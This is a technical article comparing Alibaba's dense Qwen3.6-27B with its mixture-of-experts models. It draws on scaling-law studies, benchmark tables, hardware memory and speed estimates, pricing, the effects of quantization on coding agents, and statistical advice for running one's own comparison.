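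An experiment by DeepSeek suggests that such a table can matter for programming. DeepSeek trained a model with a similar table, called Engram, and then switched the table off. By Kellogg's reading of the results, scores fell by 24 to 42 percent on code benchmarks and by 56 to 71 percent on factual recall. These losses probably overstate the table's value, because a model trained without one would have stored some of the same knowledge elsewhere.

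Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, helps separate the effects of Qwen4's architecture from those of its training. According to SemiAnalysis, it has the n-gram embeddings that are one of Qwen4's innovations, although it belongs to the Qwen3.8 generation. It scored 58.7 on DeepSWE, far above the dense Qwen3.8-27B's 42.2 and only 3.1 points below Qwen4-35B-A3B. Most of the December gain on that test was therefore possible without Qwen4's training. Flash-Next also scored well above Qwen4-35B-A3B on FrontierCode, a software engineering test, with 27.1 to 16.1, and led it on Terminal-Bench 4.1. A dense Qwen4-27B would allow a cleaner comparison. Many developers had expected Alibaba to release one, according to 智东西, but the company's first open Qwen4 model was the 35B-A3B.

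## What controlled studies say about dense and mixture-of-experts models

Controlled studies can isolate the effect of the design better than Alibaba's scores can, because researchers train many small models from scratch on the same kind of data and vary the number of experts. In these studies, adding experts consistently lets a model store more knowledge with little extra computation. The results are mixed on how much it helps with reasoning and programming, and whether the dense or the mixture-of-experts model does better often depends on what the researchers keep equal.

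### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers usually estimate training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), with a simple formula:

C = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active parameter to process the token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. With 10²⁴ FLOPs, a dense 27B model could train on about 6.2 trillion tokens, and an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters on about 9.8 trillion. If both trained on the same amount of text, the dense model would use more compute.

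| Held equal | Advantage of the MoE model | Advantage of the dense model | Usual result in small-scale studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | More total parameters | None | MoE wins on knowledge, mixed results on reasoning |
| Training compute, any total size | More total parameters, often more tokens | Often more active parameters | MoE predicts text better |
| Total parameters and training compute | More tokens | More active parameters | Depends on the active share and the budget |
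| Total parameters and tokens | None | More active parameters | About even on knowledge, dense wins on reasoning |

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B meet none of these conditions, except perhaps equal training compute, which Alibaba hasn't disclosed. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are a closer match, at least in total size.

### More experts for the same training compute

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied the total size and sparsity of MoE models. Sparsity is the share of experts that a token doesn't use. In the 397B model, a token uses ten of 512 routed experts, so the sparsity is 98 percent. When the researchers fixed training compute and didn't limit model size, training loss fell steadily as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so the same compute could train them on more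 tokens.

They proposed this formula for the loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity, so 1 − S is roughly the active share. The first two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The third depends on the active share, and the fourth lets the effect of that share vary with the model's size. The last term, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

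A limit on total size changes the result. When size and training budget are fixed, loss falls and then rises again as sparsity increases. The best level of sparsity is higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets. A developer with a lot of compute and a strict size limit should therefore build a denser model. A company making a 27B model for people with one graphics card is roughly in that position.

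Later work supports much of this. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to new training runs and found that greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss at all five compute budgets it tested. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 controlled experiments at Tencent, also found that the best share of active parameters falls as the model's total size grows.

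### Equal memory

MoE models have a reputation for wasting memory, because the idle experts still take up space. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, challenged this with more than 280 training runs on models of up to 5 billion total parameters. Each token used one expert. For a given number of experts, their formula is:

L = m × (active parameters)^μ + n × (tokens)^ν + c

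The values of m, μ, n and ν change with the number of experts. For a dense model they are 30.36, −0.1817, 53.98 and −0.1965, and for a model with four experts they are 24.85, −0.1731, 87.70 and −0.2192. The constant c is 1.364 for both. The next table shows the formula's results for two models of the same total size and training compute.

| | Dense | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
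| Active parameters | 1.1 billion | 426 million |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Loss from limited active size | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Constant | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Predicted loss | 2.62 | 2.60 |

Using fewer parameters per token raises the MoE model's loss by 0.11, but training on the extra text lowers it by 0.12. In actual training runs at this size, the MoE models also reached a lower loss than the dense models.

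The advantage disappears when the budget is large and the memory small, because the model has already seen so much text that more helps little. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their formula to find the best number of experts (one means a dense model) for three common hardware setups, allowing for a cache of 16,000 tokens.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
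| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

If Alibaba trained its 27B model on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of compute. At that level the formula favours a dense model for a single 80 GB card and an MoE model for a server with eight of them. By this measure both of Alibaba's designs were sensible choices, and neither is better in general. But the formula is only a rough guide at this scale, because the 397B model is about 80 times as large as the largest model in the study and has many small experts instead of a few large ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect smaller experts to make MoE models more efficient.

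### Equal memory, compute and data

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang, et al., 2025) makes a stricter comparison by also training both designs on the same text. The study covered nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. With equal total parameters and compute, the 2-billion-parameter MoE models beat the dense model when they used between about 15 and 48 percent of their parameters per token, with the best results at about 20 percent.

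At that share, the MoE model needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model. To equalize the data, the researchers had the MoE models read the same text several times, and they still reached a lower loss than the dense models. But the repetition reduced their knowledge: the best 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 32.9 to 24.6 percent, about what random guessing would score. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also reports that MoE models overfit more to repeated data, so the MoE models' advantage under strictly equal conditions may not carry over to tasks that need facts.

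The dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models performed about equally on code. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter MoE model, trained without reusing text, with a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute.

| Code test | Dense, 5.45 × 10²¹ FLOPs | MoE, 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 7.35 | 6.80 |
| DS-1000 | 5.70 | 6.90 |
| HumanEval | 22.56 | 21.34 |
| LeetCode | 1.49 | 1.67 |
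| LiveCodeBench | 4.21 | 4.63 |

The MoE model leads in three rows and trails in two, and the gap on HumanEval is only two problems. It still matches the dense model with about half the compute. But these problems are short and both models fail most of them, so the results are weak evidence about agents that repair whole projects.

Li and colleagues found that using 20 percent of the parameters per token was best at every size they tested, which conflicts with the finding that larger models should be sparser. They argue that Abnar and colleagues trained their larger models too briefly. Both Qwen mixture-of-experts models are well below 20 percent, with the 397B model using 4.3 percent of its parameters per token and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using 8.6 percent. If the range of 15 to 48 percent also holds for larger models, a dense 27B model should beat the 35B-A3B for the same training compute, which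 would fit Qwen3.6-27B's lead over that model in coding. If the best share keeps falling with size, 4.3 percent may suit a 397B model well.

### Do experts help memory more than reasoning?

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the idea that experts help a model remember more than they help it reason. It begins with two proofs about single-layer models. To memorize n arbitrary examples, a dense model needs roughly n parameters, all of them active. An MoE model also needs about n parameters in total, but only about √(nm) of them have to be active, where m is the length of the token's vector.

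The other proof concerns a reasoning problem, whether a network of points contains a two-step path from one given point to another. If the vector is too short, it can't carry enough information about the connections, and no number of experts solves the problem. A dense model with a somewhat longer vector can. (Qwen3.6-27B does have a longer vector than the 397B model, but both have many layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them.)

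Experiments supported this. The researchers trained models on invented phone books and recorded the largest one each could recall with at least 90 percent accuracy. This maximum size depended on total parameters, and an MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. When the task was to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, extra experts barely helped, but a longer vector improved performance.

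Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. MoE models matched dense models of the same total size on questions about the world but did worse on commonsense and mathematics. MoE and dense models that predicted text equally well also reasoned about equally well, so the experts didn't damage reasoning, but they improved it less than they improved memory.

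Researchers have since confirmed the finding about memory on much larger, commercially released models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual knowledge in 41 open MoE models. Total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41 percent. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that dense and MoE models follow the same trend in factual recall when compared by total parameters. Qwen models tended to fall below the trend, which suggests that training matters too.

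The evidence on reasoning is less settled. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed always lowered the training loss and improved factual recall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts improved results at first and then worsened them. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better on reasoning.

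This study also trained models mostly on educational Python code and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Sparser models did better when few parameters were active, but the best results shifted towards denser models when many were. This is the most direct controlled evidence that a dense design can help with code.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems raised scores, and so did sampling 128 answers to each problem and taking the most common. But with either method, the models with too many experts still scored lower than the others. If the same holds at Alibaba's scale, post-training alone wouldn't fully make up for a design that is too sparse.

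But the result depends on the amount of training data. Reasoning performance peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. Below that ratio, each expert is probably trained on too little text to learn much beyond facts. For the 397B model, that ratio works out to about 8 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used at least that many, the model wasn't short of data, and its extra experts may have helped it reason. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets could favour sparser models even for reasoning.

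*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports results of that kind. More sparsity improved both the average over 14 benchmarks and the reasoning score, which combined GSM8K with a set of difficult puzzles. At a training budget of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, MoE models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1.0 billion. That budget covers about 280 billion tokens for the smaller models, by the formula for training compute. A model with eight times as many total as active parameters would have had more than 100 tokens per total parameter, far above 20. The two studies are therefore compatible if experts limit reasoning only when training data is scarce. None of the 14 benchmarks tests programming.

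Reasoning at length before answering could also help a sparse model make up for doing less computation per token. Abnar and colleagues found that written-out reasoning helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, the dense Qwen3.6-27B gained more from reasoning than the 397B MoE model, though their different training could account for that.

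### The square-root rule

People who compare open models often use a shortcut to convert an MoE model into a dense one of equal ability:

equivalent dense size = √(total parameters × active parameters)

The square root of total times active parameters, in billions, is about 82 for the 397B-A17B and about 10 for the 35B-A3B. By this rule, Qwen3.6-27B beat the equivalent of a dense model about three times its size, although the 397B-A17B has about fifteen times as many total parameters.

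The rule has a thin basis, since it wasn't fitted to experiments. Recall's *Stanford CS25*, a summary of a lecture on Mistral's Mixtral models, lists it as a rule of thumb for estimating a model's ability. On the forum Hacker News, coder543 dismissed it as years old and probably no longer relevant. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a related rule, justified by intuition, that applies the square root only to the experts and counts all other parameters in full. By that version, the 397B model is equivalent to about 64 billion parameters instead of 82 billion.

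Still, the rule agrees with some measurements. Li and colleagues cite an MoE model from DeepSeek, with 16 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters, that matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. The rule predicts that it would match a dense model with 6.3 billion. The rule fails when the two designs have equal compute instead of equal data. It predicts that a 7-billion-parameter MoE model that uses 20 percent of its parameters would match a dense model with about 3 billion, but Li and colleagues' model of that kind beat a dense model with 7 billion.

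A single equivalent size also ignores differences between tasks. The 397B model should roughly match a dense 397B model on knowledge tasks if knowledge follows total parameters, but it would match only a dense 17B model on reasoning tasks if reasoning followed active parameters alone. The square root is just the midpoint between those two sizes on a logarithmic scale.

Among the Qwen3.5 models, the rule predicts the order 397B-A17B (82 billion), 122B-A10B (35 billion), 27B and 35B-A3B (10 billion). Their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores follow that order, but the 397B and the 27B tie on SWE-bench Multilingual. The rule works less well across generations because it leaves out training. It gives 10 billion for Qwen4-35B-A3B, or 13 billion with the model's lookup table, but that model beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B on most of Alibaba's tests.

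### Alibaba's knowledge and reasoning scores

Outside coding, the 397B model leads Qwen3.6-27B in 10 of the 12 knowledge and reasoning rows of Alibaba's model card, as copied on Hugging Face. The table shows all 12, plus SimpleVQA and the scores of two other Qwen models.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 86.1 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 85.2 |
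| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 93.2 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 65.6 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 90.5 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.5 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 24.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 80.7 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 80.4 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.0 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 90.7 |
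| HMMT, November 2025 (mathematics) | 89.8 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 92.6 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about pictures) | 56.0 | 67.1 | 56.1 | 58.9 |

Some of these gaps mean little. For instance, the 27B model's 0.8-point lead on AIME is about a quarter of one problem in a 30-problem contest. Averages over each group are more informative, although they mix tests of different difficulty. The next table counts SimpleVQA separately. A negative number means the model named first trails.

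| Comparison | Four knowledge tests | Eight reasoning tests | SimpleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B over Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B over Qwen3.6-27B | 2.3 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0 | 2.1 | −2.8 |

The comparison between the two Qwen3.6 models fits the idea that experts mainly help memory. The dense model's lead is larger on reasoning than on knowledge. On SimpleVQA the MoE model, which has more total parameters, scores higher. The Qwen3.5 comparison fits less well. The 397B model uses fewer parameters per token than the 27B, yet its average lead is as large on reasoning as on knowledge. Its extra experts seem to have helped with both, as in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*. (The groups overlap, since HLE also requires a lot of knowledge.)

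### Memory or newer training?

Two things could explain why the 397B model leads on knowledge while Qwen3.6-27B leads on agentic coding. One is that the 397B model's extra experts mostly store facts, and a coding agent needs fewer stored facts because it can read the project's files and run its tests. The 27B model's greater computation per token would then matter more. The other is that Alibaba aimed its newer post-training at coding, and the architecture has little to do with the lead.

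The memory explanation could account for the older 27B model nearly tying the 397B on the SWE-bench tests, but it can't explain why the same model was well behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent can also look things up.

Newer training explains why the 27B design moved ahead only in April, and the scores outside coding fit that explanation. Between the two generations, the 27B model gained only 0.1 points on SimpleVQA and lost 0.3 on HLE, so the new training evidently added few facts. The coding lead therefore comes mainly from training, while the 11-point deficit on SimpleVQA probably reflects the smaller model's limited capacity to store facts. The 397B model may still do better on coding tasks that depend on facts the agent can't look up, such as the behaviour of an obscure, undocumented library.

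## Choosing a model to run: memory, speed, price and a test of one's own

People who run a model on their own hardware usually have to choose between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B based on memory rather than benchmark scores. The 27B model fits on one graphics card, while the 397B model needs a server. People who rent a model over the internet have a freer choice, because the larger model often costs no more.

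### Memory

At two bytes per parameter, the 27B model's weights take 55.6 GB and the 397B model's take 807 GB. The 4-bit quantized version of the 27B model that Willison tried on release day takes 16.8 GB, and the same proportional reduction would bring the 397B model to about 244 GB.

The KV cache takes up memory in addition to the weights. The table allows for a context of 131,072 tokens, about the minimum that Alibaba advises, at two bytes per number in the cache. All sizes are in GB.

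| Version | Weights | Cache | Total | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, 4-bit | 16.8 | 8.6 | 25 | One 32 GB card |
| 27B, 8-bit | 29 | 8.6 | 38 | One 48 GB card |
| 27B, 16-bit | 55.6 | 8.6 | 64 | One 80 GB card |
| 397B, 4-bit (estimate) | 244 | 4.0 | 248 | Two 141 GB cards |
| 397B, 16-bit | 807 | 4.0 | 811 | A server with eight 141 GB cards |

The software also needs some working space. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) ran the 8-bit version on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. It used 41 GB in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and 28 GB in Apple's MLX software.

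A 24 GB card, such as the RTX 4090, has slightly too little memory for the first row of the table. Migdał reports in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* that the 4-bit file of the successor model, which has the same layout, leaves room on such a card for about 64,000 tokens of context. Storing the cache at lower precision makes room for more. One user whom Migdał quotes fitted a 6-bit version and 123,000 tokens of context into 28 GB by using a 4-bit cache. A 4-bit cache could reduce accuracy somewhat, since a coding agent relies on the cache for exact names and file contents.

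### Speed for one user

To produce a token, the hardware must read every active parameter from memory once. The arithmetic takes much less time. A card that performs 100 trillion operations per second gets through the 27B model's 54 billion in about half a millisecond, but reading 16.8 GB at 1,000 GB per second takes 17 milliseconds. For a single user, the memory therefore sets the limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / data read per token

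With these figures, the limit is 1,000 / 16.8, or about 60 tokens per second. A long context lowers it, because the hardware also reads the cache. At 64,000 tokens, the cache adds about 4.3 GB and the limit falls to 47.

For each token, a mixture-of-experts model reads only the experts it uses. At the same precision, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reads about 1.8 GB per token, which limits it to about 550 tokens per second. The 397B model reads about 10 GB, which limits it to about 97. So the 397B model can be faster than the 27B for one user if all its weights are in equally fast memory.

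Measured speeds are lower than these limits but show the same pattern. The table combines Migdał's tests on the MacBook, Hessling's on an RTX 5090 (*Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*) and Willison's on an unnamed machine. The other two rows come from *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* and *Qwen3.6 GGUF Smoke Tests* (2026). All figures are in tokens per second, and MTP stands for multi-token prediction.

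| Hardware | 27B | 27B with MTP | 35B-A3B | 35B-A3B with MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook M5 Max, 8-bit | 18 | 32 | 93 | 105 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 31 | about 18 | 98 | 144 |
| RTX 3090 Ti (27B at 3 bits) | – | 49 | 89 | 81 |
| RTX 5090, about 5 bits | 52 | – | – | – |
| Willison's machine, 4-bit | 25 | – | – | – |

The small mixture-of-experts model uses a ninth as many parameters per token as the dense one, but on the MacBook it is only about five times as fast. Some of the work, such as choosing experts and starting each calculation, doesn't shrink with the number of active parameters. None of these tests includes the 397B model, which is too large for any of the named machines.

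Smaller versions of a model usually run faster, but not always. On eight H200 cards, Desigeek (2026) measured 170 to 175 tokens per second for the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, 190 to 192 for the 8-bit version and only about 155 for a 4-bit version. Eight cards share the work of reading the weights, so memory speed is less of a limit, and the hardware has to convert 4-bit weights to a larger format before multiplying, which takes time.

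Multi-token prediction speeds up generation because the model reads its weights once to check several guessed tokens. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF* claims a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times, and the dense model ran 1.8 times as fast with it on the MacBook. A mixture-of-experts model should gain less, since each guessed token may need different experts. On the RTX 5060 Ti, however, the mixture-of-experts model sped up by 47 percent while the dense model slowed down by 42 percent. The result seems to depend heavily on the software and hardware, so it is worth timing generation with and without multi-token prediction before choosing.

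The length of the reasoning can matter more to a user than any of this. Artificial Analysis found that on Alibaba's own service, the 27B model took 47 seconds to begin its answer with reasoning on and 7 seconds with it off. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, lists the model's output speed at 58.6 tokens per second, so the model probably spends most of the longer wait writing out its reasoning.

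### Speed for many users

A server with many users can read the weights once and produce a token for each of them. This raises total speed considerably, even with two users. The post *North Mini Code in NVFP4* reports that Cohere's North Mini Code, another small mixture-of-experts model, produces 52 tokens per second for one user and 84 in total for two.

A dense model benefits most, because every user's tokens use the same parameters. In the 397B model, different tokens use different experts. If the router chose experts at random, eight tokens processed together would use about 15 percent of the experts in each layer, and 100 tokens would use about 86 percent. The next table shows how much data each model would then read per token at 16 bits per parameter, excluding the cache.

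| Tokens processed together | 27B | 397B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 GB | 34 GB |
| 8 | 6.8 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 100 | 0.5 GB | 6.8 GB |

The 397B model reads less from memory than the 27B model when serving a single user, but far more per token when serving a group. A small company that serves a few dozen developers from its own server should therefore get more from the 27B model. The 397B model can regain the advantage at very large scale, when a server processes so many tokens together that arithmetic becomes the limit, because it does less arithmetic per token at short and medium contexts. It can also have the advantage when processing a long prompt, since thousands of tokens go through the model at once. Coding agents read much more than they write, so prompt processing matters for their cost.

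### Price

Alibaba charges $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, according to Artificial Analysis. In May, LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) listed both models at those prices from the hosting company Novita. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* shows that Alibaba's prices vary by region. The table gives them in yuan per million tokens, with input before output.

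| Model | Beijing, requests up to 128K tokens | Beijing, 128K to 256K | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1.2 / 7.2 | 3 / 18 | 4.40 / 26.42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3 / 18 | 3 / 18 | 4.50 / 26.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 14.4 | 2.20 / 17.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 / 12 | 3 / 12 | 3.65 / 21.88 |

In Singapore the two models cost almost the same, and in Beijing the 27B model costs 2.5 times as much as the 397B for shorter requests. Memory for the weights explains little of the price because many users share one copy. Computing each token costs the provider more, and the 27B model needs less computation than the 397B only in very long contexts.

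Computation can't be the whole explanation either. Qwen3.5-27B has the same size and design as Qwen3.6-27B, but in Beijing its input costs only a fifth as much for shorter requests. Alibaba evidently charges more for the newer model because it is better or because customers will pay. Other hosts charge much less. CloudPrice lists one, LibertAI, at $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output, and Alibaba itself halves its price for batch jobs that can wait. (Qwen3.8-27B, the stronger successor, is also cheaper than Qwen3.6-27B for output in both of Alibaba's regions.)

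The price per token is a poor guide to the price of finished work. A coding agent sends its history back to the model at each step, so a long task uses a lot of input. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that an average task in the DeepSWE benchmark takes about 150 tool calls, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. Multiplying the two gives about 13.8 million input tokens, which would cost about $8 at $0.60 per million. In Beijing, the same input would cost about 41 yuan with Qwen3.6-27B and 17 yuan with the 397B model, if every request stayed under 128K tokens.

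Providers can lower this cost by caching the processed history. On models that support it, Alibaba Cloud charges a tenth of the input price for cached text, which would bring the $8 down to less than $1. The discount may not apply to Qwen3.6-27B. Artificial Analysis gives a combined price of $0.90 for a mix of seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output, which is correct only if cached input costs the full $0.60. For long agent tasks, a host with a cache discount can be cheaper than one with a lower list price.

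The number to compare is the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

If each attempt costs $1 and 60 percent of attempts succeed, each solved task costs about $1.67. A model that needs more steps can cost far more even at the same price per token. Buyers have to measure the cost per solved task themselves, because Alibaba doesn't publish how many tokens or steps its models used to get their scores.

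### What quantization costs in coding quality

Most people who run the 27B model at home use a quantized version, whereas Alibaba's scores probably come from the full 16-bit weights. Several tests from 2026 suggest that 8-bit versions lose almost nothing, good 4-bit versions lose little, and most versions below 3 bits are noticeably worse at long tasks.

Desigeek tested Qwen3.6-27B itself, without reasoning, on 34 Python exercises from the Aider Polyglot benchmark. On the first attempt, the 16-bit original solved 9, the 8-bit version 15 and a 4-bit version 14. In a later run with apparently the same settings, the 8-bit version solved only 10. That difference of five exercises between two runs of the same version is almost as large as the difference of six between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions, so the test doesn't support Desigeek's conclusion that the 8-bit version is better than the original.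 It shows only that quantization did no dramatic damage.

Another 4-bit file in the same study loaded normally but returned only punctuation for every request. A quantized model therefore needs a quick check on the exact hardware and software that will run it.

There is better evidence for the successor, Qwen3.8-27B. In Migdał's tests, the 4-bit version matched the 16-bit one on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A 2-bit version did worse and generated about a quarter more tokens on the tasks both solved, which offsets some of the speed gained from the smaller file. Two 1-bit versions scored about as well as random guessing on a science test.

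DeepSWE's tasks are longer, and they are harder on quantized models. The table shows results that Kim compiled from Kim's own runs and those of Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models. The two used different scaffolds, so each version is comparable only with the 16-bit model in the same group.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per parameter | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, relative to 16-bit |
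|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth's tests: 16-bit | 16 | 45.7 | 100% |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 41.0 | 94% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 42.5 | 96% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 33.0 | 90% |
| UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 14.5 | 69% |
| Kim's tests: 16-bit | 16 | 44 | 100% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 47 | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 46 | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 33 | 84% |

The 4-bit version solved about 10 percent fewer DeepSWE tasks than the original, but the difference is fewer than five tasks and could be chance. Below 3 bits, the losses in Unsloth's tests are too large to dismiss. Kim's own quantization method, NariQ, seems to avoid them down to 2.5 bits, partly by giving more weight to the tokens an agent writes than to the files and command output it reads. No one else has confirmed this result yet, and Kim gave each DeepSWE task only one attempt.

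Short tests can miss this damage. One 3-bit version scored within a point of the original on a mathematics contest but solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original did. An agent makes thousands of small choices in a long session, and one badly formed command or wrong file name can ruin the rest of the session. Unsloth itself advises against using 1-bit versions for agents, because these versions loop or fail to call tools.

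Quantization can also change how a model solves problems without changing its score much. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four older coding models on contest problems and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But the 16-bit version of one small Qwen model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running code, while the 4-bit version solved none without running code and 25 after running it. The 4-bit version would do much worse in a scaffold that didn't let it run code.

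The losses from 4-bit storage are small next to the benefit of fitting the model on a home computer, but even a slight loss could erase the 27B model's one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified. A buyer comparing a 4-bit 27B at home with a hosted 397B therefore can't rely on Alibaba's published ranking.

### Testing two models on one's own code

People who run the 27B model locally often judge it from a few prompts. Migdał asked for a hexagonal minesweeper game packaged in a particular way. The 27B model produced it on the first attempt, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was faster but ignored the packaging instruction. Willison called the 27B model's drawing of a pelican on a bicycle "outstanding" for such a small file. Trials like these quickly show whether a model is usable, but they can't show which of two good models is better.

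A team's own past bug fixes make the best test material. The team can set each one up like a SWE-bench task, with the old code, a description of the bug and hidden tests. The fixes should come from private code or be newer than both models, so that neither model could have seen them in training. Someone who didn't write the fix should check that the tests require only what the description states, because OpenAI often found SWE-bench tests that required more. The team should also delete the later project history from the test copy of the code, or an agent may look up the fix.

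Both models then need the same scaffold, tools, prompts, context window and token limit. A fair time limit is harder to set because it makes the result depend on the hardware too. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in four more runs than the 16-bit version. It generated 41.5 tokens per second, compared with 23.3, and two of the four successes would have run out of time at the lower speed. Unless speed is part of the question, limiting tokens or steps and recording the time separately is better.

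Running many agents at once can cause the same problem. *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (2026) reports a best score of 46.0 percent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, far below Alibaba's 69.2. After reading the logs, the tester suspected that some time-outs were not caused by the model and planned to rerun the test with fewer agents in parallel. A pilot of about ten tasks, with someone reading every log, should catch such faults before the full test.

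Each model should attempt each task several times, because two runs can differ as much as Desigeek's, which scored 15 and 10 out of 34. The gap between the models is then the average, across tasks, of one model's success rate minus the other's. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these per-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each model attempts each task only once, McNemar's test can check whether the models differ, using only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed.

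Counting repeated attempts at one task as separate tasks can make a difference between models look more significant than it is. Mehboob and colleagues ran 115 problems three times each. When they treated the 345 results as independent, one quantized model seemed significantly worse than the original (p = 0.027, where values under 0.05 usually count as significant). When they treated each problem as one unit, p rose to 0.051. They were making eight comparisons, and after they corrected for that, the difference was no longer close to significant.

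The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. Suppose a team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, and expects the models to disagree on 20 percent of the tasks in single runs. The formula is:

tasks ≈ 2.8² × (share of split tasks − gap²) / gap²

With a share of 0.20 and a gap of 0.05, this comes to about 620 tasks, or 1,240 runs for the two models. If half of the disagreement comes from random variation between runs, five attempts per task lower the effective share from 0.20 to 0.12. The team then needs only about 370 tasks, but 3,700 runs. Adding new tasks is therefore more efficient than repeating runs, as long as the team can find them.

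Kim's results give a similar figure. On the 113 DeepSWE tasks, the standard errors of Kim's paired comparisons were between 3.2 and 3.6 points. Detecting a five-point difference takes a standard error of about 1.8, which would require roughly 360 to 460 tasks of that kind. (Kim's comparisons use the share of tests passed, which varies less than a pass-or-fail result.)

Few teams have that many suitable repairs, and running them is expensive. Migdał spent $804 on rented graphics cards to run the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and $502 to run the 4-bit version. The containers for the tasks cost another $759 across three versions of the model.

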